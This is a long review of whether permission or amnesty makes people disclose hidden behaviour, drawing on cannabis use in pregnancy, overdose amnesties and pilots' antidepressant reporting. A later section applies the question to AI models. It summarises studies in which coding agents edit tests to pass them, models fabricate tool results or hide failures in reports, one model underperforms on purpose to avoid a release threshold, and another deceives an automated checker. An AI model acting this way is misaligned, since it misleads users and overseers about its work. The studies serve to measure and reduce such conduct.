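Many of these policies are forms of harm reduction, which aims to limit the damage from drug use by keeping people in contact with services, even though some will keep using drugs. A needle exchange, for example, gives people clean syringes without requiring them to quit. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* also includes laws that protect people who call an ambulance for an overdose in harm reduction.

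Supporters of harm reduction often expect people to be more honest about their drug use when they have less to fear. This claim needs its own evidence, because harm reduction policies can work even if it is wrong. For example, a clean syringe prevents infection even when the person using it lies to doctors about their drug use.

### Checking patients' answers against urine tests

These studies usually measure honesty by sensitivity, the share of people testing positive for a drug who had admitted using it. The measure therefore covers only users whom the test catches.

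Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in Northern California, gives pregnant patients a questionnaire about cannabis and a urine test, usually 8 to 10 weeks into pregnancy. *Cannabis Use During Early Pregnancy Following Recreational Cannabis Legalization* (Young-Wolff, Slama and colleagues, 2024) analysed 300,993 pregnancies from 2012 to 2019. The urine test was positive in about 55 of every 1,000 pregnancies, and in 19 of those 55 the patient had also reported using cannabis, a sensitivity of about 35%. *Trends in Self-reported and Biochemically Tested Marijuana Use Among Pregnant Females* (Young-Wolff, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) found about the same sensitivity for 2009–2016.

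In another 11 of every 1,000 pregnancies, the patient admitted using cannabis but tested negative. The questionnaire covers the whole pregnancy so far, but the test detects cannabis for only up to about 30 days in regular users. Sensitivity therefore leaves out some patients who reported their use truthfully.

Patients had consented to the test, so lying carried a high risk of discovery. According to the model of the choice to disclose, this should have made honesty more attractive, yet about two-thirds of those who tested positive had not admitted their use. Some may not have thought about the test when filling in the questionnaire. Discovery may also have had few consequences, because California does not treat cannabis use in pregnancy as child abuse.

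Sensitivity was higher in Michigan, at about 58%, according to the figures in *Prevalence and characteristics of prenatal cannabis use in Michigan, USA* (Al‐Sahab, Kerver and colleagues, 2025). Researchers asked about cannabis use in two phone interviews, and patients may have found it easier to tell them than clinic staff. However, the sample was much smaller, and Michigan legalised recreational cannabis during the study.

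The choice of test can greatly change how honest self-reports appear. MDedge's *Self-report of prenatal marijuana use not very reliable* describes a study of 116 women in Colorado after legalisation. Only 6% said they had used cannabis in the past 30 days. Umbilical cord tests found traces in up to 22%, but only 10% had enough to measure. Even if every woman who reported use also tested positive, self-reports would have identified at most 27% of the women with any traces and 60% of those with measurable amounts. The cord may also contain traces of cannabis used before the 30-day period.

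### Before and after cannabis became legal

Californians voted to legalise recreational cannabis in November 2016, and shops began selling it in January 2018. When sales began, the share of Kaiser's pregnant patients who reported using cannabis jumped 21% above the existing trend, while positive tests jumped only 7%. Young-Wolff and colleagues conclude that greater willingness to disclose can't fully explain the increase in reported use, because positive tests also increased. But the larger jump in reports suggests that patients became somewhat more candid.

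*Changes in Prenatal Cannabis Use Among Pregnant Individuals From 2012 to 2022* (2024) found a bigger difference in the same health system over a decade. Reported use rose to 2.12 times its 2012 level, while positive tests rose to 1.70 times their 2012 level.

The table applies these increases to 100 patients who tested positive, assuming that 35 admitted their use at the start and that admissions by such patients grew as fast as all reports of use.

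| | Positive tests | Admitted use | Disclosure rate | Hidden users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 35 | 35% | 65 |
| When legal sales began | 107 | 42 | 39% | 65 |
| 2022, compared with 2012 | 170 | 74 | 44% | 96 |

On these assumptions, the start of legal sales raised the disclosure rate but left the number of hidden users unchanged. Over the decade, hidden use grew by almost half even though a larger share of users told the truth. Legalisation can't explain the whole change, because cannabis use was already rising and the pandemic happened during the same period.

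The increase in honesty may also be smaller than it looks. The margins of error for the two increases, 11–32% for reports and 1–14% for positive tests, overlap slightly. If legal shops attracted people who used cannabis only occasionally, reports would rise faster than positive tests without anyone becoming more honest, because occasional use is harder for tests to detect.

Legal permission alone seems to have had little effect on use. Adults could possess cannabis from November 2016, but the share of patients who reported use or tested positive did not jump until recreational cannabis shops opened more than a year later, and it rose only in places that allowed them. This doesn't settle whether permission made patients more candid, because the measure counts a patient who tests positive whether or not she admits her use.

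Tolerance doesn't always narrow the gap between reports and tests. In their earlier study, Young-Wolff and colleagues found that positive tests rose by 8.3% a year from 2009 to 2016, while California was gradually relaxing its cannabis laws, but reports rose by only 6.2%. The gap may have widened mostly in the first few years, since in their later study both rose by about 9% a year from 2012 until sales began.

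Evidence from elsewhere is no clearer. Torres, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of recreational cannabinoid legalization on utilization in a pregnant population* that recorded cannabis use in pregnancy at one New Mexico hospital fell from 34% of mothers before legalisation to 23% afterwards. More users than expected were identified only because they told staff, and fewer than expected had tested positive. Patients may have become more open, but Torres and colleagues also mention the pandemic and changes in screening. If the hospital tested fewer patients, a larger share of the users it identified would be those who told staff.

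*Association of Recreational Cannabis Legalization With Maternal Cannabis Use* (Skelton, Hecht and Benjamin-Neelon, 2021) studied 73,551 women in states with and without legal cannabis. After legalisation, women reported more use before and after pregnancy, but not during it. If legalisation had made women much more candid about using cannabis while pregnant, reported use during pregnancy should have risen too, unless actual use fell.

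*Changes in cannabis use post decriminalisation in mental health care users*, a study of South African psychiatric patients, also found little sign of greater honesty after the country decriminalised cannabis. The share who said they had ever used it rose from 50.0% to 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of all patients who tested positive in urine tests nearly doubled, from 17.2% to 32.8%, but mostly because staff tested more people. Among those tested, the share who were positive rose from about 38% to 50%. The share of patients who admitted current use rose by a similar amount, from 36% to 49%, as we would expect if use had grown and patients were as honest as before.

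### What patients tell their doctors

In Quebec, 15% of adults who treated themselves with legal cannabis did not tell health professionals about it, and another 31% told them only sometimes, according to *A description of self-medication with cannabis among adults*. In a survey of students in eastern Canada before legalisation, up to 60% said they hadn't told health professionals about their use. The two groups are hard to compare because someone who uses cannabis as medicine has more reason to mention it to a doctor than a student who uses it socially. The Quebec study also recruited mostly through social media.

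Some patients say that legalisation made them more open. *Impact of cannabis legalization on prenatal marijuana use* describes interviews with Kaiser patients, one of whom said legalisation had enabled her to talk honestly with her doctor, after which she stopped using cannabis for the rest of her pregnancy. *Discussions of Cannabis Over Patient Portal Secure Messaging* found that more patients admitted cannabis use in messages to clinicians after legalisation. Without drug tests, however, it is unclear whether a larger share of users admitted it or there were more users. The same problem affects figures from Ontario, where recorded cannabis use in pregnancy rose 2.5-fold between 2012 and 2022.

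Patients' relationship with their doctor may influence disclosure more than the law does. In *The role of stigma in cannabis use disclosure*, 42.5% of 245 cannabis users said that feeling comfortable with their health professional most influenced their decision to disclose. About a fifth never disclosed their use. In 28% of cases neither side raised the subject, so some users might have disclosed if asked.

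These patients were all talking to doctors, who normally have to keep what they hear confidential and have no power to punish it. A lecturer who receives an AI declaration also marks the essay, so even a large increase in candour towards doctors might not carry over to coursework.

### Laws that punish drug use in pregnancy

Confiding in a doctor is riskier where the law treats drug use in pregnancy as child abuse or neglect. *Pregnant women and substance use* reports interviews with mothers who had used drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Some of those who feared detection skipped appointments, avoided prenatal care or withheld medically relevant information. Others were honest because they hoped doctors and nurses would appreciate it and protect them from the worst consequences. Some women who used illegal drugs weren't afraid, because neither they nor anyone they knew had lost custody of a child.

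Women who used alcohol or tobacco were less likely to fear being identified than those who used illegal drugs, which fits the view that people are less likely to hide legal behavior. But *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy*, a review of earlier research, found that stigma was the most prominent barrier to disclosure, ahead of fear and distrust. Much of that stigma would remain if a punitive law were repealed.

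Punishment can also discourage people from asking. *Maternal Substance Use* warns that punitive laws may make patients unwilling to disclose drug use and physicians unwilling to learn about it. Similarly, a lecturer who dislikes misconduct hearings could avoid asking students whether they used AI.

*Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use* compared the share of babies born with drug withdrawal symptoms across American states. The odds of these symptoms were higher in states with punitive laws than in states without them, both in the first full year after the laws took effect and later. Laws that only required professionals to report drug use were not associated with higher odds. If fear of exposure alone drove women away from care, we might expect reporting laws to do harm too.

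However, withdrawal in newborns is only an indirect sign of whether their mothers disclosed drug use. States may also have passed punitive laws because their drug problems were getting worse. The study cites earlier research in which such laws deterred women from seeking prenatal care. Women who never see a doctor can't disclose anything to one, and they are also missing from clinics' sensitivity figures. A harsh law could therefore make the remaining patients look more honest by driving away those with the most to hide.

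### Amnesties for people who call for help

Some amnesties cover drug or alcohol offences that are discovered when someone calls an ambulance. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Medical Amnesty Gives Students Break* (2003), Cornell University's director of alcohol policy explained that the university adopted one because some students were too afraid of punishment to call for help with alcohol poisoning. Under the new rule, the caller would not face disciplinary charges.

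Lewis and Marchell (2006) evaluated Cornell's medical amnesty policy in *Safety first*. According to the Gordie Center's *What is Medical Amnesty?*, alcohol-related calls to emergency services rose sharply, and the share of cases followed by an educational session rose from 22% to 52% over two years. Keeping students in contact with services is a central aim of harm reduction. But Cornell also ran a major publicity campaign, which could have increased calls by teaching students to recognise alcohol poisoning.

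Other results are mixed. *A medical amnesty policy (MAP) increased help-seeking on campus* found more help-seeking among first-year students at a private West Coast university after it adopted an amnesty than before. A literature review by Oster-Aaland (2013) cites a 2001 study that found no difference in helping between students with and without an amnesty, and another study in which students were already willing to help. A University of Virginia guide says that there are too few robust studies to rate the effectiveness of these policies, or that the results are mixed.

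Most American states have similar "Good Samaritan" laws for drug overdoses. A Pittsburgh programme that distributes naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, collected reports from people who had used it. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* found that calls to 911 increased briefly after Pennsylvania's law took effect in January 2015. But by the second half of 2017, people called in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 16% over the full 17.5 years. Many still feared arrest, but others may have thought the naloxone had worked and nobody needed an ambulance.

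People's stated intentions look much better. In *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*, 89.6% of people in British Columbia at risk of witnessing an overdose said they would call 911. They had all learned about Canada's Good Samaritan law, but the researchers found limited evidence that the law itself had improved intentions. *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance* surveyed 75 people in Indiana who had witnessed an overdose, and those who knew about the legal protection were more likely to have called. Some may have learned about it in training that also included instructions to call.

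Evidence is also mixed on whether the laws prevent deaths. Amnesties would have more difficulty getting people to admit AI use, because people can't expect to save a friend's life by confessing to it.

### Pilots who take antidepressants

The closest parallel to limited permission is a change in the rules for American pilots. Until April 2010, the FAA generally refused to let pilots fly while taking antidepressants. They had to stop the medication for at least three months before applying for the required medical certificate. The agency then began to consider applications from pilots who took one of four drugs, including Prozac and Zoloft, for mild or moderate depression. It continued to exclude those who took other antidepressants, combined several, or had certain serious symptoms. Telling the FAA counts as disclosure because, unlike a doctor, the agency decides whether a pilot may fly and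 punishes false statements.

The FAA's *Special Issuance of Airman Medical Certificates* (2010) describes what pilots said they would do under the old ban on flying while taking antidepressants. Between 1992 and 1997, 1,200 pilots whose doctors had advised them to take antidepressants called an aviation medical service. The service told them they would be grounded until they had recovered and stopped the medication, usually for about nine months.

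| What the pilot intended to do | Number |
|---|---|
| Refuse the medication and keep flying | 710 |
| Take it and keep flying without telling the FAA | 180 |
| Take sick leave and return when cleared | 300 |

Most of the 480 pilots who planned to take the medication said they would follow the rule. The ban's largest apparent effect was to make 710 pilots refuse treatment. A count of hidden antidepressant use would not include them, although flying with untreated depression may be more dangerous than flying on medication.

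Post-mortem tests suggest much less honesty. FAA researchers found antidepressants of the same type in 61 pilots who had died in accidents between 1990 and 2001. Of the 59 with available medical records, 56 had never reported taking an antidepressant, according to *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*. The resulting disclosure rate of 5% could understate honesty among all pilots taking the medication, because those who admitted it would normally have been grounded and so less likely to die in an accident.

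The FAA combined the new permission with an amnesty for pilots who had lied on earlier applications. It would normally revoke all of a pilot's certificates for lying. In *Compliance and Enforcement Bulletin No. 2010-1* (2010), the FAA promised no enforcement action against pilots who reapplied between 5 April and 30 September 2010 and disclosed their full history of antidepressant use, the condition behind it and any related medical visits. Pilots who left something out could face action over both the new application and the old ones.

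That condition gave pilots a reason not to understate what they took, since they couldn't safely admit to a permitted drug while hiding a forbidden one. The FAA also required a psychiatrist's report and psychological tests, so it didn't have to rely on the pilots' word.

Confessing was still risky for pilots. They had to surrender their current medical certificate, and the FAA warned that not everyone would get a new one. The agency also couldn't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, although it agreed not to refer these cases for investigation. *SSRI policy gives six months to come forward*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), said the new policy could affect thousands of pilots, but that doesn't show how many confessed.

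A fair test would compare pilots' drug tests with their medical records before and after 2010. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* covers only the period after the change. Among 202 fatal American accidents in 2015, it identifies one pilot who had taken the permitted drug sertraline (Zoloft) without following the FAA's procedure. But it covers unreported illnesses and drugs that contributed to an accident, so it doesn't show how many pilots took antidepressants openly or in secret. We also can't compare this one case with the earlier 61, because drugs or psychological conditions contributed to only 19 of those accidents.

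Pilots may overestimate the risk of telling the truth. The FAA has since added more antidepressants to its list and says it denies only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose health issues. But that figure covers all kinds of health issues and leaves out the time a pilot may spend grounded while waiting for a decision.

Some pilots still don't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they fear losing their certificate. *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, found that 28.3% felt this way and that 54.0% would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers wouldn't suffer. An aviation regulator can't offer that guarantee to everyone without giving up its power to ground pilots who are unfit to fly.

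## Whether AI systems report more honestly when given permission

Telling the truth can cost pilots a career, patients custody of a child, and students a degree. An AI model has nothing like this to lose, so it isn't obvious that permission would make its reports more honest. But people increasingly rely on those reports. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run programs without supervision, and its user often reads only the summary it writes at the end. If the agent faked a test result, the user won't find out unless the agent admits it in the summary or somebody checks.

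Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. A model may conceal a failure because confident answers scored well in training, or because it was told to give an answer and its instructions didn't mention failure. Neither explanation requires the model to feel fear. Below, words such as "honest" and "confess" refer to whether what a model writes matches what it did, not to its feelings.

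"Permission" can also mean different things. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a function that passes five tests, one of which contradicts the user's description of the function.

- Permission to act: the user says that the agent may use a trick to pass the faulty test.
- Permission to admit: the trick is still forbidden, but the user says that the agent may report the faulty test and stop.
- Freedom from penalty: during training, the developer makes sure that reporting a trick never lowers the score for the code.

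Permission to act corresponds to allowing people limited AI use, and freedom from penalty resembles an amnesty. Permission to admit has no close equivalent in the human evidence because most people already know they can admit to using AI. The exception is perhaps the freelancers who would disclose AI use only if a client asked.

Threats don't seem to be the main reason models deceive. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an added inducement to deceive. In tasks where the model had to report what a tool had returned, the prospect of a reward produced the most deception in eight of the nine models. Pressure, such as a warning that the model might be replaced, produced the least in seven of them, though still more than the neutral version. Combining inducements could even reduce deception. When the researchers added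 pressure, conflicting goals and weak checks to tasks that already offered Claude Opus 5 a reward, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%.

### Permission to admit

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2026) tested whether one sentence of permission changes what models reveal about themselves. Diep told sixteen models that they were a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, then asked each one four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. Another model identified the answers that acknowledged being an AI. With no assigned role, the models acknowledged this in 99.8% of answers. As neurosurgeons, they often described medical school and years of surgery instead.

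| Answers acknowledging AI | Neurosurgeon role only | Plus "Always prioritize honesty" | Plus "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen models | 22.7% | 26.2% | 66.6% |
| Fourteen models | 23.1% | 27.8% | 63.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 53.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |

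(The row for fourteen models leaves out two whose answers Diep had to collect again at a later date.)

The specific permission sentence raised the average far more than the general appeal to honesty, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised the figure by 89.5 percentage points for Mistral Small, barely changed it for Gemma, and lowered it by 8 points for Llama 4 Scout. A developer who read only the average could easily choose a model for which the sentence doesn't work.

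The answers became more accurate, but it's doubtful that the models became more honest in general. The original prompt gave them a human biography without specifying whether to drop it when someone asked about their background. A model that described a surgical residency was playing its assigned role. The longer sentence changed the rule, resolving a conflict between honesty and the role that "Always prioritize honesty" had not settled.

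Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave a model permission to admit that it had failed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call return something useless. When told to base its answer on the tool's result, the model responded dishonestly 14.1% of the time, by inventing a balance, presenting gibberish as the balance, or making up a policy that prevented it from answering. The researchers then added an instruction to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. An instruction to check the result that did not name a way to report failure reduced them only to 6.54%.

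This suggests that models fabricate less when their instructions give them something else to say. However, the added instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text, so it may have helped the model notice failures as well as report them. Failure to notice seems to have been a large part of the problem. The model was never dishonest under the original prompt when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

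A model may not report a failure even when it gets a clear error message. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, 2025) asked eleven models questions about a file while the tools for reading it were broken. Nobody threatened the models or encouraged them to lie. GPT-4.1 answered without mentioning the failure in 27.5% of cases, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5%. One difference from tests that ask for a fictional bank balance is that a model can guess a multiple-choice answer about a report, while it has no basis for guessing the balance. Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats made concealment more common. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D has no permitted way to say that it couldn't open the file. The researchers also tried changing the prompt to reduce deception, with limited success.

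Agents can also report a problem before breaking any rule. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass them all. Any agent that passed must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On short problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest instructions, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

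On larger software projects, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under similarly strict instructions. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could submit to ask for human help, which ended the task at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict instructions had told agents to stop, but the set-up still told them to try again after each failed submission. Permission to admit a problem may have little effect if the agent is then told again to pass the tests.

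An agent that asks for help hasn't cheated yet, so it isn't confessing, but the user still learns that the test is faulty, and agents conceal fewer tricks. However, agents also gave up on some tasks they could have completed, a loss that Zhong and colleagues describe as relatively small.

### Permission to take the shortcut

Whether a shortcut breaks a rule depends on what the user asked for, which many instructions leave unclear. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used twenty small coding tasks like the example above. They told agents to follow the written description, but also that they would accept the work when all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. These three recognised the conflict in their written reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in their reports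 in only 27%.

Neither pressure nor a warning that a human auditor would review every change had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing, though the study may have missed a small one. This differs from the behavior of the tax evaders who came forward when they expected exposure.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the description priority over any test that contradicts it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 total attempts. The sentence clarified a prohibition and gave no permission, but the result shows that wording can greatly affect cheating. Concealed cheating fell to zero because the models stopped cheating, with no increase in confessions. A company that saw only the lack of faked results could mistake the effect of a clearer rule for greater honesty in the model.

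Developers can also permit misbehaviour during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose the training examples include code that cheats to pass the tests. If the accompanying prompts ask for ordinary code, the model learns to cheat when asked for ordinary code. Prompts that explicitly ask for code that only passes the tests teach it to cheat on request instead, so it should cheat less often when users later ask for ordinary code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this worked in four settings without substantially reducing the useful skills the models learned.

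Inoculated models can still misbehave. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that they rarely misbehaved by default but did so readily after a prompt such as "You are evil". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that marks the permitted misbehaviour with an invented word. Including that word in a prompt could bring the behaviour back, often even when the prompt included a statement that the model was not in the marked situation.

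These experiments measured what models did but not what they reported afterwards. Models given permission in training seem to learn when misbehaviour is appropriate, which is valuable but different from learning to be honest about it. Users may also need to know about shortcuts that were permitted. If an agent is allowed to hard-code an answer for a demonstration, whoever later deploys the program still needs to know that the answer is hard-coded.

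### Confession training

OpenAI has tried the equivalent of an amnesty by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method.

1. The model answers a request, and the training process scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. An instruction from the developer then asks the model for a separate report on that answer.
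3. In the report, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A second scoring model grades the report for honesty alone. That grade affects only how the model learns to write reports. Admitting a violation can't lower the score for the original answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confession training to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained by cheating. People who confessed in the coin-toss experiment could also keep the money, but only about one in five cheaters confessed. Confession training adds a reward for confessing, so any improvement could come from the reward as well as from the lack of a penalty.

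Barak and colleagues use an example to show why they expect honest reports. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then gives the higher expected score. Suppose also that the report's grader would accept a false denial 50% of the time and a true admission 90% of the time (the 90% is invented). The expected score for the report is 0.9 for confessing and 0.5 for lying, and the score for the code is the same either way. Confessing is better whenever the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time. It plausibly would, because a model can point to the exact line of code where it cheated.

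The example also shows that confession training does not stop the cheating, which remains the best way to score well on the code. The training also gives the model no reason to cheat just to have something to confess, because the report's score never counts towards the answer's score. Penalising admissions, by contrast, can teach models to conceal what they did, and *AuditBench* (2026) found that adversarial training made models less likely to confess hidden behaviours.

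OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess 4.4% of the time. As defined, this seems to be a share of all responses, including those that broke no instruction. The share of violations that the model failed to confess would therefore depend on how often it broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI says most of these failures to confess came from confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions.

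In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the answers and the reports. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader, which was bad at counting, accepted these labels. The grader's accuracy on the answers fell during training, but the reports became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its violations. Miscounted sentences are easy to verify once someone points them out, so the result may not hold for subtler violations.

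Barak and colleagues later compared reports before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to report that it had failed an instruction, whereas the untrained version had often reported being unsure. Reports changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved. This is better evidence of greater honesty than the prompt experiments, because the reports improved while the rules for the original answer stayed the same. However, it comes from OpenAI, which developed the method and describes the work as a proof of concept.

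Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. This gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but the omissions look a lot like understatement, since the motive was what mattered most.

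Other methods separate the report from the answer in different ways. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes, using only 770 examples. When the researchers later gave these models secret objectives and questioned them, the models admitted to the objectives too, even when told not to. Models without the training almost never did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is off while the model does its normal work. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without affecting the model's answers.

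### Why a confession may be worth little

A model may confess because it has learned that its grader rewards confession. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

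| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed would score well. Højmark and colleagues didn't test confession training, but a model like this could write excellent confessions while it believed a grader rewarded them, and stop if that belief changed. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how honestly it reports in real use.

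Pleasing the grader does no harm as long as the grader can tell whether a confession is true. It can check a specific admission, such as "I edited the third test", by looking at the third test. But if a model admits one small fault and says that everything else is fine, the grader has to check all the rest of the work to confirm it. A model that could predict which violations the grader would miss would score better by leaving them out of its report. Confession training is therefore least reliable for the violations that a developer couldn't have found without it.

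Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four of these traits in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. One trait was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been accurate. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no implanted misbehaviour that gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that came largely from the question.

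False confessions can outnumber true ones. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 of 100 tasks and confesses to 9 of them. If it also falsely confesses on 17.5% of the other 90 tasks, it produces about 16 false confessions, and only 9 of its roughly 25 confessions are true. If the false confession rate is 2.5%, about 9 of 11 are true.

The experiments on permission to admit can't detect false admissions. Every model that Diep tested really was an AI, and every tool call in the study by Sethi and colleagues had failed, so a model that admitted everything, whether or not it was true, would have had a perfect record.

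### Designing a self-report

A model given a place to report problems can still omit them. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 logs in which a tool had accepted a database query but never returned the results. Each log ended with a question that only the missing results could answer. In one condition, the model had to add a structured record after its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 of the 100 cases, the model didn't mention the missing data in its answer and wrote in the record that nothing was unresolved. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing data in both. Rocchia had created the record format and so had reason to hope for a better result.

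The model could identify the problem when the question was specific. In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked it whether any tool call had left data missing, and it answered yes for all 110 logs. A model that always answers yes would do equally well, so a designer should also ask the question about logs with no missing data. The status line used by Sethi and colleagues was also specific, and it came before the answer, when the model had not yet given a false one. A good report form would therefore include questions about particular events, such as failed tool calls and edited tests, and place the questions about failures before the request for the final answer.

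A general appeal to honesty is harder to rely on. In Rocchia's experiment, "Be honest in your response" cut the share of answers that ignored the missing data from 73% to 9%, a much larger effect than the similar instruction had in Diep's. But most of the improved answers still used old data and only added a caveat. Designers should specify what the model must do after admitting a problem, such as declining to give a figure.

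A statement of "nothing to report" should be checked. In Rocchia's logs, a simple program could have found the query with no result and rejected the record. Software could also hold back any answer that lacks the status line Sethi and colleagues required, because when models omitted it, they fabricated an answer nearly half the time.

Developers can measure honesty better than a university or an employer can, because they can create the violations themselves and keep a complete log. They can give a model one set of tasks with planted failures and a matching set without them. The first set shows what share of real problems the model discloses, and the second shows how often it reports problems that don't exist. Rocchia paired each log with missing data with one in which the data had arrived, and found no false claims of missing data in 400 answers.

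These tests should use the instructions the model will have in practice. In Diep's main experiment, the same sixteen models acknowledged being an AI in 60.1% of answers when playing financial advisers but 24.0% when playing neurosurgeons. A company that tested one role and deployed the other would have badly misjudged how often its model acknowledged being an AI.

Automated checks also miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in agents' records. The models caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on larger projects. One agent deceived the checker by claiming it had kept a wrong behaviour for compatibility with older software. Self-reports are most useful on large projects, because reviewers can use an admission to decide where to look, but a false denial is also more likely to go unnoticed there.

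## Rules for laboratories and for the use of AI models

Nobody has tested a complete set of AI rules in a research laboratory. Anyone drafting one has to combine a few direct findings about AI use with analogies from tax, medicine and aviation, and rely on argument where evidence is missing.

The head of a hypothetical 20-person psychology laboratory that measures reaction times drafts two versions of a rule on using AI for data analysis and writing. The first is an outright ban, and the second permits limited use.

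| | Outright ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Spell-checkers only | Writing and debugging code; polishing text that a member wrote |
| Forbidden | All other AI use | Choosing which data to exclude, filling in missing data, interpreting results, giving participants' data to an outside service |
| What members report | Any AI use, or "none" | Any AI use, allowed or not, or "none" |
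| To whom, and when | The data manager, before a result or draft leaves the laboratory | The same |
| If they report an allowed use | – | No consequence |
| If they report a forbidden use | They redo that part without AI | The same |
| If they conceal a forbidden use | The head decides, up to removal from the project | The same |

The two versions differ only in what they allow, and both are lenient towards people who confess.

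Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot for a script to clean her data, and the script drops every response slower than two seconds. Under the ban, she should report the script and write her own. Under limited permission, she may keep the script, but the chatbot also chose the cut-off, which breaks the rule. If she has to disclose only whether she used AI for code, she can truthfully say yes without mentioning the cut-off, which could change her results. The form should also include a question about whether AI chose any cut-off or exclusion.

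A ban would probably reduce AI use, as it did among reviewers randomly assigned to one at ICML. The case for limited permission rests on the argument that AI-written code is less dangerous when a colleague knows about it than when a student passes it off as their own, because the colleague can check it. If nobody has time to check, this advantage mostly disappears, while a ban would at least leave less AI-written code.

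### What to allow and what to ask

A rule should name specific uses, because people read vague words differently. The freelancers provide direct evidence of this, since they thought "minor tasks" covered more than their clients did. MIT's committee on AI in teaching ran into the same problem when it drew up four model course policies, from unrestricted use to a ban (MIT, 2026). The committee expects limited permission to suit many courses but says this option needs the most thought. Some people feel, for instance, that using AI to write an outline or generate a diagram is more than "support". Clear examples should prevent accidental violations, but there is no direct evidence that they make people disclose more.

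In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced a ban on job applicants' use of AI with named examples. Burleigh (2025) reported in *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* that by February the company was telling applicants not to use AI. According to Fortune (2025), applicants had to tick "Yes" or "No" to this policy and then explain in 200 to 400 words why they wanted to work there. The company said it needed to judge their "non-AI-assisted communication skills".

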